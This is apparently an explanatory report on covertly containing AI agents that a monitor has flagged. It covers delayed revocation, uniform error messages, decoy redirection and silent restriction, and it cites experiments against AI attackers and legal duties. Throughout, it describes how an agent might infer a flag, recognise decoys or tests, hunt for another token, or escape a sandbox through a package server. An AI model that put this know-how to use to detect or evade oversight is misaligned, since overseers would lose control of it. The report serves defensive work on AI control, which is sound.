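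Replacing tokens at random times helps hide a response at any time of day. With one replacement a day on average, the chance of one in any given hour is about 4%. Including other faults, an unflagged agent's token fails in about 6% of hours, and a failure raises the probability of a flag to 12%. To raise the hourly failure rate to the 50% in the first calculation, the company would have to replace tokens about every hour and a half on average. Random replacement no longer hides the response once a renewal is refused.

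FlipIt also assumes that retaking control takes the attacker some effort. A thief has to steal each new token, but the company gives the invoicing agent one whenever it asks. No replacement schedule, however fast, will make such an agent give up. Routine rotation protects the company against stolen or leaked copies of a token, but it contains the agent only when somebody refuses a renewal.

The model also leaves out partial containment. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends the game to insiders, keeps the rule that no player can control only part of the resource. The game therefore can't represent a team that removes some of an agent's permissions and leaves the rest.

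### Waiting a random time before responding

Random rotation changes how often unflagged agents lose access. With a random delay, the team waits an unpredictable time after flagging an agent before cutting its access, so that the loss no longer closely follows the action that caused it.

In the earlier example, an automatic system revoked the token within two minutes for half of all flags, which raised the probability of a flag to 88%. The table shows the effect of spreading the same revocations evenly over longer periods. It assumes that a monitor might flag the agent only for the salary file, and that the token fails about halfway through the period. The last column gives the harm an agent does before revocation if it does one unit per hour.

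| When the team revokes the token | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a flag | Average harm before revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | 750 | 88% | Almost none |
| At a random time within 1 hour | 26 | 21% | 0.5 units |
| At a random time within 8 hours | 4 | 4% | 4 units |
| At a random time within 24 hours | 1.8 | 1.8% | 12 units |

Most of the benefit comes from the first hour of delay. Extending the delay from 8 hours to 24 lowers the probability by only about two percentage points but triples the harm. The team should also use the delay to look for other footholds, since otherwise the disguise is its only benefit.

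A delay makes it harder for an agent to tell when the flagged action happened, but the agent can still see what access it lost. If the invoicing agent loses access only to the salary file, it can probably guess which action mattered, even after eight hours. The delay can also mislead an innocent agent. If it loses its token just after sending an ordinary invoice, it may conclude that sending the invoice was the problem and not send the next one.

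Online games provide a real example of delayed responses. Riot Games doesn't always ban cheaters from its shooting game VALORANT as soon as it detects them. Chavez, a data engineer on the team for Vanguard, Riot's anti-cheating system, explains why in *Vanguard x VALORANT*, a post written four years after Vanguard's release.

If Riot banned every cheater immediately, developers who sell cheating software could use the bans to test Riot's detection. They would change the software, try it on a new account and see whether Riot banned the account, repeating this until they worked out what Riot was detecting. According to Chavez, delaying the bans slows this testing, so Riot's detection methods remain useful for longer.

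During the delay, other players go on losing matches and ranking points to a cheater whom Riot has already detected. When Chavez wrote the post, Riot was developing a feature called Ranked Rollback, which would restore the lost points after a ban. The harm an agent does is often harder to reverse. A company can restore an altered invoice, but it can't recall salary data that an agent has sent to a stranger.

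The delay makes it harder for a banned player to work out how Riot detected the cheating, but the player still knows that Riot has acted against the account. A security team may want to protect its monitor in the same way, particularly if the monitor watches many copies of an agent. To hide the flag itself, which is what matters in the invoicing case, the team also needs to make the eventual loss of access look ordinary.

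Chavez reports that Riot banned more than 3.6 million accounts for cheating in those four years, but doesn't compare delayed bans with immediate ones. The post explains Riot's reasoning but doesn't show how much longer a detection method lasts when bans are delayed, or how many more matches cheaters spoil in the meantime. Riot eventually reverses 4% of its cheating bans because somebody had taken over the player's account. A team that delays containment could use the time to look for such mistakes, though Chavez doesn't give that as a reason for waiting.

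### The same message for every failure

When error messages are uniform, their wording adds nothing to what the agent learns from the failure itself. If expired and revoked tokens produce the same error, the invoicing agent's estimate stays at the original 29%. If only revoked tokens produce a particular message, the agent can be almost certain that somebody revoked its token, which rules out many of the innocent explanations.

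Payment companies face a similar problem when someone tries to use a stolen card. The payment processor Stripe gives merchants a code for each declined payment. If the code indicates a lost or stolen card, suspected fraud, or a match with the merchant's own block list, Stripe advises the merchant to withhold the reason and present the refusal as a "generic decline". The same category covers cards declined for unknown reasons, so a thief can't be sure that anyone has reported the theft.

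Many other decline reasons remain specific. Stripe has separate codes for an expired card, a wrong security code and insufficient funds. For the first two, it advises asking the customer for another card or the correct code. This helps honest customers pay, but it leaves fewer innocent explanations for a generic decline.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 declines involve theft or suspected fraud, 90 have unknown causes and 900 have causes the merchant can name. If the merchant uses a generic message only for the first two groups, 10% of generic declines involve theft or suspected fraud. Using it for all 1,000 would lower that to 1%, but 900 customers would have to find out for themselves what was wrong.

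Likewise, a vague error hides token revocations well only if routine expiries produce it too. But then agents and the people who maintain them lose information they need to fix ordinary faults. An agent that can't tell why its token failed may also be more likely to look for another token, as the agent at PocketOS did after a credential mismatch.

Customers whose card is declined with a generic message can ask the card issuer for more information, which is easier for the card's owner than for a thief. Stripe also shows the merchant the reason through its dashboard and API. A company could similarly send agents the same error whatever the cause and give the reason to the person responsible for them. This works only if the agent can't read that person's messages or the records where the company keeps the reason.

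Stripe's guidance shows that a large payment company considers a generic message worthwhile, even though it will confuse some honest customers. The guidance gives no figures for how often a specific message warns a thief or how much fraud the generic one prevents.

### Changing access for a whole group

In the earlier example, the probability of a flag fell from 29% to about 3% when the agent learned that its colleagues' tokens had failed too. But the example assumed that only 5% of revocations affected the whole department. If the company routinely revokes everyone's tokens whenever a monitor flags one agent, and the agent knows this, its colleagues' token failures are no longer strong evidence that it wasn't flagged.

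With ten agents in the department, the result is the same as when ten agents share a token, so each has about a 9% chance of having been flagged after a failure. In a group of 100, each agent's chance is 1.6%, barely above the original 1%. However, the whole group would lose access in about 56% of hours, because there are so many agents that a monitor might flag.

The company can limit the disruption by quickly giving new tokens to the agents it doesn't suspect. But if the flagged agent is the only one refused a token, the refusal again reveals which agent was flagged, especially if the agents can tell each other whether they received one. If the company instead withholds every token until the investigation ends, the whole department has to stop work so that one flag stays hidden.

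A lasting change to everyone's permissions avoids this problem. Suppose the company closes the salary records to every agent that doesn't need them. The flagged invoicing agent loses access along with the others, and the company never has to single it out by refusing it a renewal. The change also causes little disruption, since none of these agents needed the records. It hides the response better than a mass revocation does, but it protects only the salary records. The agent keeps its token and can still open everything else the token gives access to.

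The timing can still point to the invoicing agent if the records close two minutes after it read the file. The company could make all such changes at the end of the working day, but the agent could keep reading salaries until then.

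## Covert containment and its limits

When a company hides its response among routine changes, the agent can still notice that it has lost access to something. Covert containment tries to avoid any noticeable loss by making the agent's requests still seem to succeed while preventing them from doing harm.

Defenders can contain a suspect covertly in two main ways. In redirection, the defender moves the suspect's session to a decoy, a fake environment that records activity and holds nothing of value, and cuts off its access to the real systems. In silent restriction, the suspect stays in the real system, which reports that the suspect's actions have succeeded even though they have no effect.

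### Moving the suspect to a decoy

*From Patches to Honey-Patches* (Araujo, Hamlen and colleagues, 2014) introduced honey-patching, which applies redirection to software flaws. An ordinary patch adds a check that makes a program refuse any request that would exploit the flaw. An attacker learns from the refusal that this flaw is closed and can try another.

A honey-patch makes the same check as an ordinary patch but responds differently to a request that fails it. *Deception-Enhanced Threat Sensing for Resilient Intrusion Detection* compares the two for a program that reads an item from a list. Both patches check whether the requested position is past the end of the list. If it is, the ordinary patch stops the program, while the honey-patch, which differs by only one line of code, sends the session to a decoy.

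On a web server, the process works like this:

1. The check catches a request that would exploit the flaw.
2. The server copies the attacker's session, in its current state, into an isolated container.
3. It removes other users' data from the copy, since a busy web server holds such data in its memory.
4. The copy still has the flaw, so the exploit succeeds there.
5. The attacker's later traffic goes to the copy, where the defender can record it and leave false files.

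Araujo and colleagues built honey-patches for three widely used web servers, including Apache, and reported minimal overhead. Ordinary visitors should notice little difference, because their requests pass the same check a normal patch would apply, and the server makes a copy only when a request fails it.

A monitor's flag can trigger the same kind of move. In the invoicing case, the company would prepare in advance a copy of its file store that contains invented salaries. When the monitor flags the agent, a gateway sends the agent's requests to the copy, and the real file store stops accepting the agent's token. The agent sees no refusal because its requests no longer reach the real file store.

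Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested redirection against AI attackers. Before each attack, Claude Opus 4.8 read a web application's source code and planned fake pages and credentials for it, which typically cost $2.00 to $2.40. During the attack, a router without an AI model checked for clients that used the fake items or attacked parts of the application marked as risky in the plan. When a client did either, the router sent all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, which held a fake secret.

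One attacker was Opus 4.8 itself. The other was ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions, running on a DeepSeek model.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised without a defence | Compromised with redirection | Exploit worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
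| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The last column suggests redirection worked as intended. Many of ARTEX's exploits succeeded against the copy, so the attacker got the result it was trying for while the real application stayed intact. The zeros are less certain than they look, because each task ran once per setup and nine of the first 40 had no valid run with ARTEX under redirection. For the 30 tasks where ARTEX had succeeded without a defence and had a valid run with a defence, Roh and colleagues calculate that the true rate of compromise could be as high as 11.6%.

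The experiment did not include a router that blocked the same clients instead of redirecting them, which might have protected the applications just as well. It therefore shows that redirection can contain an AI attacker, but not that the disguise adds protection.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) did separate the two effects, though for a decoy credential and not a decoy environment. A small AI model tried to export protected records from a test service that leaked a real key, and succeeded in all 20 sessions. It failed in all 20 when Ghifiardi closed the leak, and in all 20 when he replaced the real key with a fake one. The fake key prevented no more exports than closing the leak did, but it exposed the model in 19 sessions, and the service then automatically revoked the model's access.

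This supports using decoys mainly to detect misconduct. OpenAI plans to add "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems as part of its response to the July incident, but gives no details. Tripwires are a weaker basis for containment when the legitimate users include AI agents. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an agent doing legitimate work used the fake key even though it had the correct one, and lost its access.

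### Actions that only seem to succeed

Online platforms have long used hidden bans, often called shadow bans. A banned user can still write posts and see them, but other users can't see them. The method is useful against spammers, who might open a new account within minutes if they knew about the ban. Unlike the delayed bans in VALORANT, a hidden ban protects other users immediately.

Reddit, a discussion site, first used hidden bans against spam and later also used them on people who broke other rules. In November 2015 it introduced open suspensions for most human users, describing them as a transparent alternative. A person who doesn't know about a ban can't appeal it or correct the behaviour that led to it.

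A company could apply the same idea to the invoicing agent:

1. The agent asks to save a changed invoice.
2. A gateway puts the change in a holding area and leaves the real invoice alone.
3. The gateway returns the usual success message.
4. If the agent opens the invoice again, the gateway shows it the changed version.
5. After the investigation, a person applies the change or discards it.

Silent restriction is simpler to set up than a decoy because the company doesn't have to copy its systems or invent their contents. But if the gateway holds back only changes, the agent can keep reading real salary records. That may be acceptable if the gateway also holds every outgoing message and no other agent can read this one's notes. Otherwise the team has to block access to the salary records, which the agent may notice, or replace them with false ones, which turns that part of the system into a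 decoy.

Hiding the containment also takes more work the longer it lasts. If the gateway holds an email to a supplier, the supplier won't answer, and the team has to decide whether to invent a reply. Silent restriction therefore seems better suited to an investigation that lasts an hour than to one that lasts a week.

### The harm has to stop

Both methods count as containment only if they stop the harm. If the agent can reach real systems from a decoy, the defender has only delayed it, and may have stopped worrying about it too early.

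OpenAI missed such a route in July, when agents reached the internet through its package server. For high-risk work, the company now intends to block indirect routes too, with separate controls around each sandbox and around the wider cluster of machines. A decoy that uses a company's real login or package server would have the same weakness as OpenAI's old sandboxes.

The real application is also exposed until the defender moves the suspect. In the ARTEX tests, the router typically confirmed an attacker after five or six requests, which took between 20 and 27 seconds. That was sometimes too late to stop Opus 4.8, which compromised the real application in four of the 40 tasks and, in another, obtained the real secret before the router had confirmed the model as an attacker.

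The plans identified the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 cases. In the other 17, the router could catch the attacker only if it first touched a fake item or attacked another part marked as risky. This happened often enough in the tests, but a different attacker might go straight to the flaw.

Decoys do much less if the real target stays open beside them. Roh and colleagues describe two other systems from 2026 that leave it open, AgentTrap and AgentSnare. AgentTrap reduced the attack success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. AgentSnare had no reported real compromise on 15 tasks, but it protects the target only while the agent chooses the decoy instead. In two of Ghifiardi's early sessions, an agent ignored every decoy and exported the real records after six requests.

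An agent moved into a decoy also keeps its credentials and whatever it has already learned. If the invoicing agent's token still works at a service that the gateway doesn't cover, the agent can keep using that service, so the team has to make every real service reject the token at the moment of the switch. If the agent can reach a real message board from inside the decoy, it can still pass on what it read before the switch.

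Stopping the run avoids nearly all of these problems, so a decoy is worth its extra risk only if the team learns enough from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has a 5% chance of finding an overlooked route out of the decoy and doing 100 units of harm, an average of 5 units. If watching the agent has a 10% chance of revealing another foothold that would have caused the same harm, the decoy prevents an average of 10 units and is worth the risk. If the team could find most footholds in the transcript anyway, and watching adds only a 2% chance, the decoy prevents an average of 2 units and stopping the run is better.

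This comparison often favours stopping the agent when the company runs it. Redirection makes more sense for a company in Hugging Face's position, which could not shut down the agents attacking it. If it blocks them, they may look for another way in, whereas a convincing copy of its systems could keep them busy while the company fixes the real weaknesses.

### Whether the disguise holds

The best evidence on human attackers comes from the Tularosa study. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed its results for 123 professional red-teamers, who attack networks with permission to find their weaknesses. Each spent a day attacking a simulated network of 50 real machines. For two of the four groups, the network also contained 50 decoys, which looked much like real machines in a scan but couldn't be broken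 into. One group with decoys and one group without them were warned that there might be deception on the network.

| Group | Participants | Average successful exploits reported | Average alerts for one common exploit on real machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

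Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys. In the groups with decoys, 52% of the commands that included a machine's address used a decoy's address.

People who faced decoys and had been warned about deception made the least progress on both measures, so Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggested that decoys may work better when attackers know about them. A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect on performance.

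Participants who faced decoys without a warning often kept repeating attacks that could not work. They received 3,015 failure messages for the common exploit, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups. The researchers think these participants blamed themselves or their tools.

However, the study provides little evidence about moving a suspect to a decoy partway through an attack, because the decoys were on the network from the beginning and participants never saw one replace a real machine. Participants also had only a day, while more than half said their usual assignments last a week or longer. A real intruder with more time and more to lose might check more carefully. But these decoys were very simple, and ones that let an attack succeed might be harder to recognise.

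Tests on AI attackers have given mixed results. In Roh and colleagues' tests, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs with decoys. In five of those 30 runs, it accepted the planted secret even though its report called another item a decoy. Opus 4.8 submitted no planted secrets in 80 runs, but that doesn't show that it recognised the copy, since it may not have found the secret or may have chosen not to submit it. The researchers also captured the two attackers' answers in different ways.

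Both attackers had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but neither had a method for detecting decoys. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), one attack agent correctly identified decoys in 97% of cases when its prompt included clues for recognising them, and in 19% without them. A disguise that works against today's agents could therefore fail quickly once somebody prepares an agent for it.

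Containment may not need to be disguised for some agents. In Ghifiardi's last test, three agents lost their access after using the fake key, and the service openly refused their requests. They made 58 more requests, sometimes trying the same key again minutes later. These agents used a small model, and a stronger one might have inferred from the refusals that it had been flagged.

Decoys resemble test environments, so research on whether models can recognise tests is also relevant. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 records of tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both the model and people did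 better on records of agents using tools than on ordinary chats, which suggests that agents may be hard to deceive with decoys.

Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones still make mistakes in both directions. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, while Claude Mythos 5 mistook real security scanners for part of an exercise.

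An agent that recognizes a decoy has much stronger evidence that it was flagged than a failed token would give it, because companies rarely build fake file stores for innocent reasons. But it may decide that it is in a test, since AI models are often tested. The flag then stays secret, but if the agent behaves well because it thinks it is being graded, or badly because it thinks nothing is real, the team learns little about what it would have done with real files.

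### Users who rely on work that never happened

Covert containment can do more damage than an open block when the flag is wrong. If the invoicing agent gets an error, it can tell its user that the invoices aren't saved, but under silent restriction it reports in good faith that they are. The user may then promise a customer a refund that never arrives, or close the month's accounts using figures that exist only in the holding area.

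This harm can spread to people who have never used the agent. A customer who receives no invoice doesn't pay, and a colleague may order supplies assuming the customer has paid. With a decoy, the agent may also bring false information back into the real business, such as an invented salary that somebody copies into a budget.

How often this happens depends on the rate of wrong flags, which current tests measure poorly. Roh and colleagues had a program follow ordinary links through the application after 117 runs. The router never moved it to the copy, but the program did not log in, search or upload anything. Their router never moves anyone back, so a wrongly flagged user would stay on the copy. They advise operators to keep a way to release people.

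One way a company can reduce the damage is to hold the agent's work instead of discarding it, then apply it if the flag proves wrong. If 80 of 100 agents were flagged wrongly and each saves ten invoices before the team clears it, staff have 800 invoices to release, some of them already late. Held work may also conflict with changes other people made in the meantime.

Another option is to tell the user but not the agent. A manager could call the user and say, "Don't rely on anything the agent sends you this afternoon." This prevents most of the harm to the user, as long as the agent can't read the user's messages and the user isn't under suspicion. If the user may have planted the harmful instruction, the team has to weigh the risk of alerting an attacker against the harm to an innocent user who isn't warned.

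A company can also limit how long covert containment lasts and what it is used for. Ghifiardi recommends reversible and narrow responses to decoy alerts, and his system restored access after 15 minutes. A company might allow silent restriction for an hour, only for actions it can easily carry out later, and never for payments, medical records or emergency messages. For most suspected agents, an open pause would do less harm than covert containment.

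Someone in the company also needs to know which actions were faked. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes software that would defend military networks while hiding its actions from hostile software. The paper acknowledges that such a defender might disable friendly programs or destroy important data. Its design would let a human or automated controller observe and direct the defender whenever communications allow. A company can keep track more easily than a military can on a battlefield, so it should record every action it has faked in a place the agent can't reach.

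### Honesty towards models

Covert containment also deceives the model. Other models may learn from published reports that companies use decoys, and may then become less willing to trust real systems.

Such a model could be fairly good at recognising decoys and still usually be wrong when it concludes that it is in one. Suppose 1% of environments are decoys, and the model correctly identifies 80% of them but also mistakes 20% of real environments for decoys. When it concludes that it is in a decoy, it is right only about 4% of the time. The other 96% of the time, it is treating a real system as fake, and might delete a database because it believes nothing depends on it.

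Something similar happened to people in the Tularosa study. One participant who had been warned, but whose network contained no decoys, reported that the network was "filled with deception" and that they had spent most of the day on false trails. This kind of mistake helps a defender when an intruder makes it, but it is a fault in an agent that a company relies on for daily work.

Fake success messages could also make models doubt real assurances, and open containment depends on models trusting them. A security team may want to tell an innocent agent, "We have paused your access while we check something, and your work is safe." An agent that expects companies to fake success messages has less reason to believe this and may look for another token.

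Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the character and conduct the company wants the model to have. Anthropic says in it that it cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance this against other considerations, for example when testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or impractical to create for real. It hopes to help Claude trust it "when it counts" and to establish trusted communication in both directions.

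That allows some deception, but the example concerns tests. Using a decoy on a suspected agent in live use goes further, because a faked success message can mislead a customer, while a test normally affects nobody outside it. The promise also comes from Anthropic, so it doesn't bind a company that pays to use Claude and builds its own decoy.

Under the constitution, Claude should also behave the same way whether or not anyone is observing it, and be especially careful before concluding that a situation isn't real. If training achieved this completely, suspecting a decoy would do little harm, because the model would still treat it as real. The Mythos 5 example suggests that training hasn't fully achieved this.

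Defenders can reply that they don't owe a suspected intruder the truth, and that police use undercover officers without destroying all trust in strangers. This comparison is somewhat persuasive for an agent that is actively attacking somebody. It is less persuasive for a company's own agent after one suspicious action, since most such flags may be wrong and the company will probably want to keep using the same model.

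A company can often keep a flag secret without making a false statement. For example, it can return an error without a reason instead of reporting "Saved" when nothing was saved. Withholding the reason damages trust less than a false message does, so it seems sensible to do that where it is enough. The company could also disclose that it may use decoys against suspected agents, and promise never to deceive them in one designated channel. It would have to keep that promise even during an incident, when breaking it might be useful.

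### What platforms have to tell account holders

The law protects the person or company that holds an account, not the agent that uses it. When a team restricts its own agent on its own systems, it usually has no outside account holder to inform. An online platform that restricts a customer's account may have a duty to explain why, even if an AI agent was operating the account.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service, which stores content for its users, to give a user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it restricts them for content it considers illegal or against its terms. The duty covers removing or demoting content, stopping payments, and suspending a service or an account. The user must receive the statement by the time the restriction begins.

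The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule or law it relies on, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge it. The Act's introductory text lists shadow banning among the restrictions it covers. In July 2024, a court in Amsterdam found that the social media company X had broken Article 17 by limiting the visibility of a user's account without properly explaining why.

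The duty doesn't apply if the service has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive, high-volume commercial material. The introductory text links the second exception to bots and fake accounts, so services can still use hidden bans against much of the spam they were invented for. Article 17 also excludes removals ordered by a court or other authority, which have separate rules.

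An AI agent running an ordinary business account wouldn't fall under these exceptions merely because it is software. If a code-hosting site suspends the invoicing agent's account for breaking its terms, the company that owns the account should get the reasons at once, and so will the agent if it reads the company's email. The explanation only has to be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances, which may let the site leave out exactly how it detected the problem.

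### How banks handle a frozen account

Banks have almost the opposite duty. Under EU and British anti-money-laundering law, a bank that reports a suspicion to the authorities must not tell the customer it has done so. In Britain, a bank employee who tips off a customer in a way likely to harm an investigation can go to prison.

A British bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money typically proceeds as follows:

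1. An employee reports the suspicion to the bank's money-laundering officer.
2. The bank holds the payment and asks the National Crime Agency for consent to make it.
3. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it doesn't reply in that time, the bank may go ahead.
4. If the agency refuses, the bank has to wait up to another 31 days while investigators decide whether to seek a court order. A court can extend this by up to 186 days.
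5. If the customer asks about the delay, staff give a neutral answer that doesn't mention the report.

Customers can see the freeze because their payment doesn't arrive. The law forbids the bank from explaining the freeze, but doesn't require it to pretend that the payment went through. A false confirmation could leave a family believing it had bought a house, so banks accept that some customers will guess the reason.

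EU law allows a bank to hide its suspicion completely in some cases. If refusing a payment is likely to frustrate efforts to pursue the people behind it, the bank may make the payment and report it immediately afterwards. The customer notices nothing, but the money has gone, so this is closer to monitoring than to containment.

A neutral answer can still reveal a suspicion, as Shah v HSBC showed. In 2006 and 2007, HSBC delayed four payments for Jayesh Shah, a businessman with investments in Zimbabwe, while it reported its suspicions to the authorities. It told him only that it was complying with its legal obligations in the UK. Shah said a former employee who was waiting for one of the payments heard this explanation, concluded the bank suspected money laundering, and told the Zimbabwean police. According to Shah, the Zimbabwean authorities then seized his investments. He sued the bank for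 more than $300 million. The High Court ruled for HSBC in 2012, finding that its suspicion was genuine and that it had been entitled to withhold the reason for the delays.
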